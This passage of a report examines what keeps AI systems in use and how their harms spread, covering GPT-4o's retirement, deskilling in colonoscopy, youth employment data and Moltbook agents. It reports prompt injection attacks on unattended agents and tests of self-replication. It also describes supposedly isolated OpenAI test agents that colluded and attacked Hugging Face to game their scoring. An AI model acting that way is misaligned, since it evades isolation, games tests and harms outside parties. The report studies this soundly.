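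OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that means all ChatGPT users, it includes people on free accounts, who had not been given the model back, so the share among subscribers must have been higher. Such a small percentage can also be many people, since 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be half a million.

OpenAI faced no technical obstacle to removing the model from its own product, but doing so meant angry customers and perhaps cancelled subscriptions. A large company with a popular replacement can withstand that, but it would be much harder for a small company whose income came mainly from a few devoted users of one chatbot.

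Removing a system can also hurt its users. The UK AI Security Institute studied a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions. During an outage on 10 June, posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average. Many people who posted during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some said they were losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities. People who post during an outage are probably more upset than most users, so these posts cannot show how common such reactions are. Still, in a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 4% said they used AI for emotional support or company every day. A developer that discovers a harmful defect in a companion chatbot may therefore have to choose between leaving it running and distressing people who rely on it.

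OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans also directly shaped the models that replaced it, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These models let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth or enthusiasm. A friendly tone is usually harmless, but a company that brings back what users miss about an old model could also bring back a defect they enjoyed, such as flattery. Outside ChatGPT, software developers could still use GPT-4o itself in their own products through OpenAI's programming interface.

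### Doctors' skill after AI assistance

If people lose a skill because an AI system does the work for them, removing the system can leave them worse off than if they had never had it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect a patient's bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark possible growths on the screen.

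In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those they did without AI in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. That is six fewer patients in every hundred, with a margin of error from about two to ten. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

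The study measured an outcome that matters to patients, since a missed adenoma can become cancer. But it did not randomly assign procedures to AI or no AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season. Three months is also a short time, and all the centres were in one country.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that measured how doctors perform after AI is taken away. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth in the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across.

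| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone than before it was introduced. Of the 13 doctors, six found fewer polyps, five found more and two found about the same number.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, detection at a hospital that switched the software off would worsen briefly and then recover.

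The Norwegian result has other possible explanations. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to judge their skill well. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial also counted polyps by their estimated size, a less well-tested measure than the adenoma rate used in Poland.

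All the doctors in both studies had learned to do colonoscopies without AI. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 before the trial began. A doctor who trained with AI from the start might have no earlier skill to recover, and a hospital staffed by such doctors would find the software much harder to give up.

AI can also help people learn. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian programmers took up fewer new programming languages during the ChatGPT ban, which suggests that the chatbot had been helping them take up new ones. But they may not have been able to use those languages without it, so the result does not rule out dependence.

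A hospital can remove the software fairly easily. The harm to patients depends on how long doctors' detection rates stay lower afterwards and how many adenomas they miss during that time. Hospitals could reduce this harm by having doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, although the Polish doctors were already doing some, and it may not have been enough.

### OpenClaw, Moltbook and self-replication

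An agent can keep working after its owner has stopped paying attention, unlike a chatbot, which waits for someone to type. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program, first released in November 2025 according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). People install it on their own computers, where it runs continuously in the background, connects to their messaging apps and does jobs for them. Owners can give it recurring tasks, which it repeats without further instructions.

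On 28 January 2026 Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for such agents. It works much like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents write the posts and comments and people can only watch. Owners connect an agent by installing a set of instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that these tell the agent to check in with Moltbook every 30 minutes, download the site's latest instructions and follow them. The agent might then read the feed, comment on a post or write one. It will therefore go on posting even if its owner forgets about it.

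Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced them to about 17,000 human owners. One researcher also showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts because the site did not limit registrations. The number of accounts is therefore almost useless as a measure of how many agents were running.

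It is also hard to know how much people steered the agents. A person had to verify each agent by email and with a post on the social network X. Moltbook's own instructions urged agents to take part and to be "the friend who shows up", so an agent that kept posting may have been following instructions. Owners could also write files describing their agent's personality and how it should behave. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that these files stay on private machines that Moltbook cannot access. Researchers who read only the public posts therefore cannot tell whether an agent came up with an idea or its owner asked for it. Several popular Moltbook posts were manifestos against humanity, and any of them could have been the agent's idea or its owner's.

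These agents keep running mostly because nobody has to do anything to keep them going, though several groups could stop them. An owner can easily shut down the program or unplug the computer. Moltbook's operators could close the site or change the instructions that agents download. Many of the agents also depend on hosted models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose providers could cut them off. Removing OpenClaw itself would be much harder. It is open-source, so anyone with a copy can keep running it, and owners who lose access to a hosted model could switch to an open-weight one.

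An unattended agent can also start doing something its owner never wanted. An early report on Moltbook counted 506 prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. If the owner rarely checks on the agent, such an attack could go unnoticed for a long time. The owner could switch the agent off but would not know there was a reason to.

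An AI agent that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to remove, because switching off the first machine would leave the copies running. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves this way. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

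The institute cautions that the tests simplify what a model would face in the real world, where it would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of five steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time. Real steps would also differ in difficulty, and the models did worst on the later ones, including keeping access to a computer once they had copied themselves onto it. The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, and it had found no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being asked. But its results stop in summer 2025, so they do not cover models released since.

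### Which routes have the best evidence

A route can have little evidence behind it and still be dangerous, especially if it is new. Ranked only by how well the evidence shows that they keep a system or its effects in place, the routes come in this order:

1. **Copies.** Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, and other people went on sharing it. The same could happen to any popular open-weight model.
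2. **Users' attachment.** Protests brought back a model that its owner had already removed. This route ranks below copies because OpenAI could overrule its users, and six months later it did.
3. **Reliance by organisations.** Italian programmers were somewhat less productive without ChatGPT, and many Italians looked for ways around the ban. That supports an ordinary kind of reliance, in which removal is unpopular and costs money. The later steps of the production web remain fiction.
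4. **Loss of skill.** The Polish study found a decline while doctors were still using AI, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss after they stopped. There is no good evidence yet that lost skill has forced anyone to keep an AI system.
5. **Agents that keep running.** OpenClaw agents can work for long periods without supervision, but nothing about Moltbook suggests that owners who wanted to stop their agents were unable to. The evidence that an agent could escape its owner's control by copying itself comes from simplified tests.

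## How fast the effects spread

When an AI system is hard to remove, people need to catch its harms early, and how early depends on how fast its effects spread. AI spreads in two ways, at very different speeds.

The effects of an AI system can spread through adoption or through updates. Adoption is slower because people and firms have to hear about a new use of AI, such as a chatbot that helps with homework or a program that sorts job applications, then try it and change some habits. This takes months for a popular phone app and can take decades for a whole industry. In an update, a developer replaces the model behind an existing product, and its users get the new behaviour within days. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter people, reached ChatGPT's users in two days.

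The effects of AI spread through adoption, which takes months to decades, and through updates to systems already in use, which take days. Most public argument about the speed of AI concerns adoption, because surveys of users, firms and workers measure adoption. Updates spread this quickly mainly among hosted models, since developers cannot change other people's copies of an open-weight model.

### Doubling times and detection lag

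While an AI system is gaining users, a delay in noticing a harm lets it reach more people. If the number of users doubles every *D* months and the harm goes unnoticed for *t* months, it reaches 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup> times the starting number. Suppose a new app has 10,000 users when it starts giving harmful advice, and its users double every month. After three months the advice has reached 80,000 people, and after six months, 640,000.

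ChatGPT's user growth slowed after October 2025. It had 500 million weekly users in March 2025, more than 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. The number grew by a factor of 1.6 in the first seven months, a doubling time of about 10 months, and by a factor of at most 1.5 in the next eleven months, a doubling time of about 20 months. At the earlier pace, ChatGPT would have had about 1.7 billion weekly users by September 2026.

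The table gives the factor by which the number of users grows before anyone notices a harm.

| Detection lag | Users double every month | Every 10 months | Every 20 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 2 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 3 months | 8 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 6 months | 64 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| 12 months | 4,096 | 2.30 | 1.52 |

In the case of ChatGPT users' mental health crises, about five months passed between the first odd emails to OpenAI's leaders in March and the release of GPT-5 in August. If ChatGPT's weekly users doubled every ten months, they would have grown from 500 million to about 700 million in that time. That would have added about 200 million people, but most of those exposed in August were already using ChatGPT in March.

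For a product this large, the number of users at release matters more than how fast that number grows. If an update harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would have about a 90% chance of containing no cases. Among 500 million users there would be 5,000 cases, and among 1.2 billion there would be 12,000. Nearly all of these people would be exposed in the first few days, so finding the problem sooner would do little to reduce their number. But it would shorten each person's exposure, which matters a great deal if the harm builds up over weeks of conversation.

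A large user base can also shorten the time it takes to detect a harm, because 5,000 cases are easier to notice than one. This depends on users recognising the harm and complaining about it, as they did with the flattery, which they won't do if each case looks like an ordinary private misfortune.

Weekly user numbers are a crude guide to how fast the effects spread. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot every night, and only OpenAI can count its users. The numbers are high enough that a faulty update could reach a very large number of people, but they don't measure how much those people's lives have changed.

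### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Employment records are better evidence of social change. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks, then compared employment in those groups by age.

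Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

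Young people's employment declined mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment did not follow the same pattern where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Both findings are consistent with AI having replaced some entry-level work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, such as being more likely to require a degree and more likely to be doable from home. The economists therefore estimated how much of the gap between the most and least exposed groups remains after adjusting for such differences.

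| Adjustment | Change in young workers' employment, most exposed group relative to least exposed |
| --- | --- |
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the remaining gap could be zero. The adjustment for education is hard to interpret. If the pandemic damaged the education of young graduates, it could have lowered demand for them even without AI, and the smaller, adjusted figure is the better one. But language models are especially good at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach. If that is why exposed jobs tend to need degrees, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists were trying to measure.

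Employment in the exposed jobs boomed relative to other jobs early in the pandemic, then began losing ground before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly its relative position of 2018 and 2019. If the decline were only a reversal of the boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. This is good evidence that the end of the boom doesn't explain the whole decline, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rest.

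David Deming, an economist at Harvard, thinks remote work is more likely than AI to have caused the fall in junior hiring. He points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely. But remote work can't easily explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in exposed jobs that people have to do on site, such as bank teller and receptionist.

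The payroll sample may also overstate the national effect, because it contains too many large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with about 13 points in the payroll data, and the true figure in the survey could be zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both put the gap above 20 points. They differ mainly on education, health care and public administration. The finding is therefore much better supported for white-collar industries than for the whole economy.

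Government employment records offer a partial check. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared combinations of industry and state, such as finance in New York, instead of occupations. In the 20% of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment. As in the payroll data, this was mainly because employers hired fewer people.

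Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, which is surprising if AI was the cause, because very few firms were using AI in the first months. Some employers may have hired less in anticipation of AI, or the few firms using it may have been large, but an immediate drop also fits a cause that predates ChatGPT.

If AI did cause most of the gap, the change was slow compared with a model update, since it took more than three years to reach 19%. It was still hard to detect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap in August 2025, about 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and in late 2026 economists were still arguing about the cause. A government that wanted to act would not know whether to change its policy on AI, remote work or education. Even a harm that spreads only as fast as people adopt AI can therefore grow faster than it is corrected, if people take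 years to notice it and then cannot agree on its cause.

### What firms report

In September 2023, 3.7% of firms in the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey said they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. If AI were changing the economy quickly, most firms would presumably be using it, and many would be earning more or spending less because of it.

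The share has risen a great deal since then, but nobody can measure the rise exactly because the bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes. On the same question, the share rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate it would double in a little over two years, so firms are adopting AI more slowly than individuals are adopting ChatGPT.

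The survey counts each firm once, so a bakery with five employees has the same weight as a bank with 50,000. If large employers adopt AI first, the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than 22%. The question also does not distinguish a firm that occasionally writes an advertisement with a chatbot from one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. The figures are good evidence that most American firms did not report using AI in 2026, but they are weak evidence of how much AI matters in the firms that did.

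The consulting company McKinsey surveys a group that comes disproportionately from large organisations. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey's 2026 survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. In the previous edition, *The State of AI in 2025* (2025), 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. Most American firms are small, so the difference in samples probably explains much of the gap between McKinsey's figure and the Census figure.

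Even in this group, the effect on earnings has not spread. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), about 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains and enterprise impact* gives the same figure for the year before, although the summary of the 2025 edition gives 39%. The share did not rise by either figure, yet eight in ten respondents in 2026 said that AI had improved their own productivity.

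The difference could have several explanations. Workers may spend the time they save on other things, the software may cost as much as it saves, or people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Competition may also force companies to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, in which case AI would be changing the economy without raising anyone's profits.

The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because it relies on people's impressions rather than company accounts. It also records whether AI affected earnings, but not by how much. If every company that gained from AI in 2025 gained three times as much in 2026, the share would stay the same. The flat figure is therefore evidence that the benefits are not reaching many new organisations, but weaker evidence that they are not growing.

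Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, significantly more for entry-level than for experienced staff.

In an experiment, Rost and Stephany also asked each manager to imagine that the firm had a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or called for judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who imagined the more complex work were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee, by about half a point on a five-point scale. These answers describe intentions, and firms may act differently. But if firms give routine junior work to AI, they will also lose the usual way of training experienced staff. That problem would take years to show up, because today's experienced staff are already trained.

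### Recent graduates in summer 2026

Most American students graduate in early summer and look for work at the same time. If AI had sharply reduced the demand for beginners, unemployment among recent graduates should have jumped in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a jump in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate.

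Fairlie and Wu studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks, so they calculated a second rate that includes them, which was nearly two percentage points higher.

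On either measure, unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do remotely, which supports Deming's explanation.

Recent graduates still had a higher unemployment rate than workers overall in June 2026, at 5.7% compared with 4.1%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that count graduates up to age 27 (KERA News, 2026). Fairlie and Wu argue that the summer of 2026 was not unusually bad for graduates compared with the previous four years. Any damage that AI had already done by 2025 would therefore be part of their baseline. A household survey also includes only a limited number of graduates aged 22 to 25, so a modest rise in unemployment could go undetected. Fairlie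 and Wu make no strong claim about what AI has or has not caused.

Their result and the Stanford payroll study could both be right if AI has changed which jobs young people get more than it has changed whether they get one. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job managing a shop would be missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data and counted as employed in the unemployment figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs, enough to keep their total employment within about 2% of its November 2022 level. Some of the young people who end up in different jobs will earn less, and neither study measures how many.

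The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market for young workers. Unemployment has risen over the last three years for those without degrees as well as for graduates, even though graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This is reasonable evidence that something else has hurt young workers in general, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect from AI, especially since the payroll study found declines in exposed jobs that few graduates do.

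### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform society. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society, but slowly enough for people to adapt.

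*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress in AI into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into applications, people adopt the applications, and organisations change how they work to make good use of them. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models, a code editor that uses them, individuals making simple apps with the editor, and a world of highly personalised software. A breakthrough in the first stage can happen overnight without speeding up the last one.

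Narayanan and Kapoor see a different obstacle at each stage. A method that does well on tests may not make a reliable product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers spend little of their time answering exam questions. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn from mistakes on public roads. Much of a company's knowledge is not written down, so an AI system can't read it.

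High-stakes uses spread even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications in which software predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals also have good reason to be slow to adopt predictive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one from the company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on doctors having already spotted the illness.

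The adoption of electricity is an example of slow reorganisation. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning to explain why adoption figures for AI can be misleading. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product's release, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults after three years. But most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Computers also cost far more than a chatbot, so buying one was a bigger commitment.

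The evidence from firms in 2026 largely supports this account. Many more people used AI than in 2024, but most American firms did not report using it, and the share of organisations where it affected earnings stayed flat. If AI caused the decline in AI-exposed jobs for young workers, that decline fits the account less well, because a 19% shortfall in under four years is fast for the job market. But it doesn't refute a prediction about the whole economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a few occupations, such as translation and copywriting, have already lost many jobs.

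"AI as Normal Technology" addresses how quickly people adopt AI. In response to the objection that software can reach billions of devices at once, it says that adoption is about "software use, not availability". That is a good answer for a new product, which people can ignore, but not for an update to a product they already use. Those people have already changed their habits, and the developer is changing what those habits expose them to. The paper's own examples of failures that testing missed include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. The paper counts this as a minor case because nothing very important depended on the chatbot. That is fair, but it reflects how people were using the chatbot, not how slowly it reached them.

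Slow adoption limits how much damage a fast update can do. If generative AI accounted for at most 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024, an update that made every chatbot useless for a day could have disrupted at most 3.5% of that day's work. The limit rises as firms rely more on AI. An accounting firm might take five years to rebuild its work around a hosted model, but the developer could then replace the model in two days unless the contract prevented it.

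Working hours are also a poor measure of some harms. Some people had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and this did not depend on employers first reorganising work around it. For harms to individuals, the number of users and the time they spend with the product matter more than its effect on productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor continue to defend their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which addresses common misunderstandings and announces a book for 2027. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that superintelligent AI could bring changes unlike those of any earlier technology, and suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is so, people's motives for believing a forecast don't affect whether it is correct.

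A better reply is that AI could do some of the adapting itself. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, but an agent might learn how a company works from its files and messages and adapt to it. The company would then have to change much less, and the last stage could take a few years instead of a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that the agent still needs knowledge nobody has written down, and that managers will not trust it with important work until it has proved reliable.

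McKinsey's survey is an early test of who is right. According to IDM, 12% of respondents in 2026 said their organisations were expanding the use of agents in information technology, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. These figures are low even though small firms and sceptics did not dominate the sample, so agents had not yet removed the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If the figures for manufacturing and other physical industries rose sharply within two or three years, their forecast of decades would look much too slow.

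## Why the social effects are hard to predict

A fast-spreading harm does less damage if someone has foreseen it, but before a release, a developer has to guess how millions of strangers will use a system and how everyone else will respond. These guesses go wrong mainly because real users differ from testers, people change their behaviour in response to the system, the system interacts with other systems, and some effects stay small until they pass a threshold. Forecasters who overlook these things can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI to do far more harm than researchers have since found.

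### Users who differ from testers

A test shows only how a system affects the people who take part in the test. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1 in 20 people who use it during a mental health crisis, and to nobody else. If its developer tests it on 10,000 volunteers, 10 of whom are in crisis, there is a 60% chance that none of them gets dangerous advice. If the developer then releases it to 10 million people, and 200,000 of them use it during a crisis, about 10,000 will get dangerous advice. The developer could have asked clinicians to play patients in crisis before the release, but would have had no reason to unless it already suspected the problem.

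Tests can also exaggerate an effect. In several experiments, chatbots changed people's opinions on subjects such as vaccination and climate change. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of AI's influence on elections, point out that the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots. Voters at home don't have that incentive and can end the conversation whenever they like. Studies that ask people how persuasive they find a message also report much larger effects than studies that measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

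### People who respond to the system

Most tests leave out how people will react to an AI system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that a deployed system changes the environment around it, so good behaviour in testing does not guarantee good results in society. Großmann thinks that even an aligned system, one that acts in accordance with human intentions or values, could do serious harm once people and institutions start reacting to it.

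Großmann's clearest example is predictive policing, in which a program uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but by chance the records show slightly more in one of them. The program sends more officers there, they see more crime because more of them are looking, and the new records lead the program to send even more officers. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues, which showed that this loop can run out of control even if officers accurately record the crime wherever they go. A trial on last year's records would miss the problem, because last year's officers were not following the program.

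Großmann's paper is a position paper with no new data, and this example shows that such loops can happen but not that they are common. Some empirical evidence does support him. Colonoscopy software may have made the Polish doctors who used it worse at finding adenomas without it, and no test of the software's accuracy on video could have revealed this effect. However, the Norwegian trial found no lasting decline.

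People's reactions can also reduce a harm. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, they ridiculed it within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Großmann pays more attention to feedback loops that amplify a harm than to reactions that reduce it. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people and institutions shape AI's effects, but adds that institutions adapt to new capabilities in ways that can create new risks.

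He also suggests that AI could change the standards by which people judge it. For instance, widespread use might make people more willing to let AI systems act for them. Some GPT-4o users found later models cold, perhaps because GPT-4o had changed what they expected from a chatbot, or perhaps because they had always preferred a warm one.

Großmann is right that deploying a system can change its environment, but the size of the change varies between systems. A rain forecast does not change the weather, but a program that screens job applications may do well on last year's applications and badly on next year's, once applicants have learned to write for it. Developers can often spot this risk before release by asking whose behaviour their test held constant, but it is much harder to predict what those people will do instead.

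### Many systems at once

Two programs that are harmless on their own can produce an absurd result together. Suppose one bookseller's program sets its price 1% below a rival's, and the rival's program sets its price 30% above the first seller's. Each time both programs update, the price rises by about 29%. After ten rounds of updates, a $20 book costs about $250. Neither seller would find the fault by testing their own program against fixed prices.

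Something similar happened in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share prices, which had already fallen that day, dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. According to the US regulators who investigated it, one firm was using a program to sell a very large number of futures, which are contracts tied to the future price of shares. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased trading volume, so the first program sold even faster. Researchers have since disputed how much that program contributed to the crash, but no single firm had designed the collapse.

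The damage was largely reversible. An automatic safeguard on the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and the stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Some investors who had sold at low prices still lost money. Markets are unusually easy to repair in this way because exchanges record every trade and can cancel it. There is no similar way to reverse the effects of a conversation that persuaded someone to leave college.

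Language models can also behave differently in groups than they do alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a simple game played by 24 agents running the same model. In each turn, two agents paired at random each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group.

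With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter. This happened within 15 rounds for three of the models and took longer for the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

The groups developed preferences that the agents lacked individually. When agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M with no history, they picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third encounter, they picked M about 56% of the time. Agreement on M became more likely than agreement on Q, a bias that the individual trials had not revealed.

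The researchers found the preference for one letter by testing agents in groups, so a developer can learn about some interactions before release. They also wrote every instruction the agents received, so hidden instructions from owners cannot explain the result, as they might on Moltbook. But this preference is trivial, the points gave agents a reason to agree, and every agent in a group ran the same model. Real agents will have different models, owners and goals.

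A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents in the test apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. Together, the agents did things that none could have done alone. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

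The incident happened in an internal OpenAI test, not a public release, although the agents attacked a real outside company. The conditions were also unusual, because faults in the test made some tasks impossible and gave many agents the same reason to look for a way to cheat. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often released agents with different owners would work together, but much stronger evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss dangerous behaviour. Engineers could have checked beforehand whether the agents were isolated, but would have found it much harder to foresee that hundreds of them would attack an outside company. OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards.

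### Effects that appear only past a threshold

Some harms stay almost invisible until a system reaches its limit. Suppose a planning office can read 200 objections a month and normally receives 100. AI makes objections easier to write, and the number rises to 190. The office still reads them all, so someone assessing the effects at that point would find no harm. When the number reaches 250, the office falls behind by 50 a month, and after a year it has 600 unread objections. Großmann warns that many institutions assume that sending hundreds of comments or applications takes time and money, and that they depend on that friction.

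A small increase in someone's abilities can also be enough to let them do something they couldn't do before. In another of Großmann's examples, a small group of hackers would normally give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software, but an AI system explains how the software is structured and helps them read its logs. Each answer would be acceptable on its own, but together they may make the attack possible.

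Ashery and colleagues let groups of agents settle on one of two letters, then introduced a "committed minority" of agents that always chose the other. If the minority was too small, most of the group kept its letter, but above a certain size everyone switched. That threshold ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% case was a single agent in a group of 48. Agents in that group could see only their last three encounters, which may have made them easier to sway. With one model, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

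Human thresholds vary widely too. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people that support a threshold of about 25%, and studies of real social change that suggest anything from 0.3% to 40%. A forecaster could be right that a threshold exists but wrong about its value by a factor of more than a hundred, and so could easily miss a sudden change or predict one that never happens.

### The disinformation forecast for 2024

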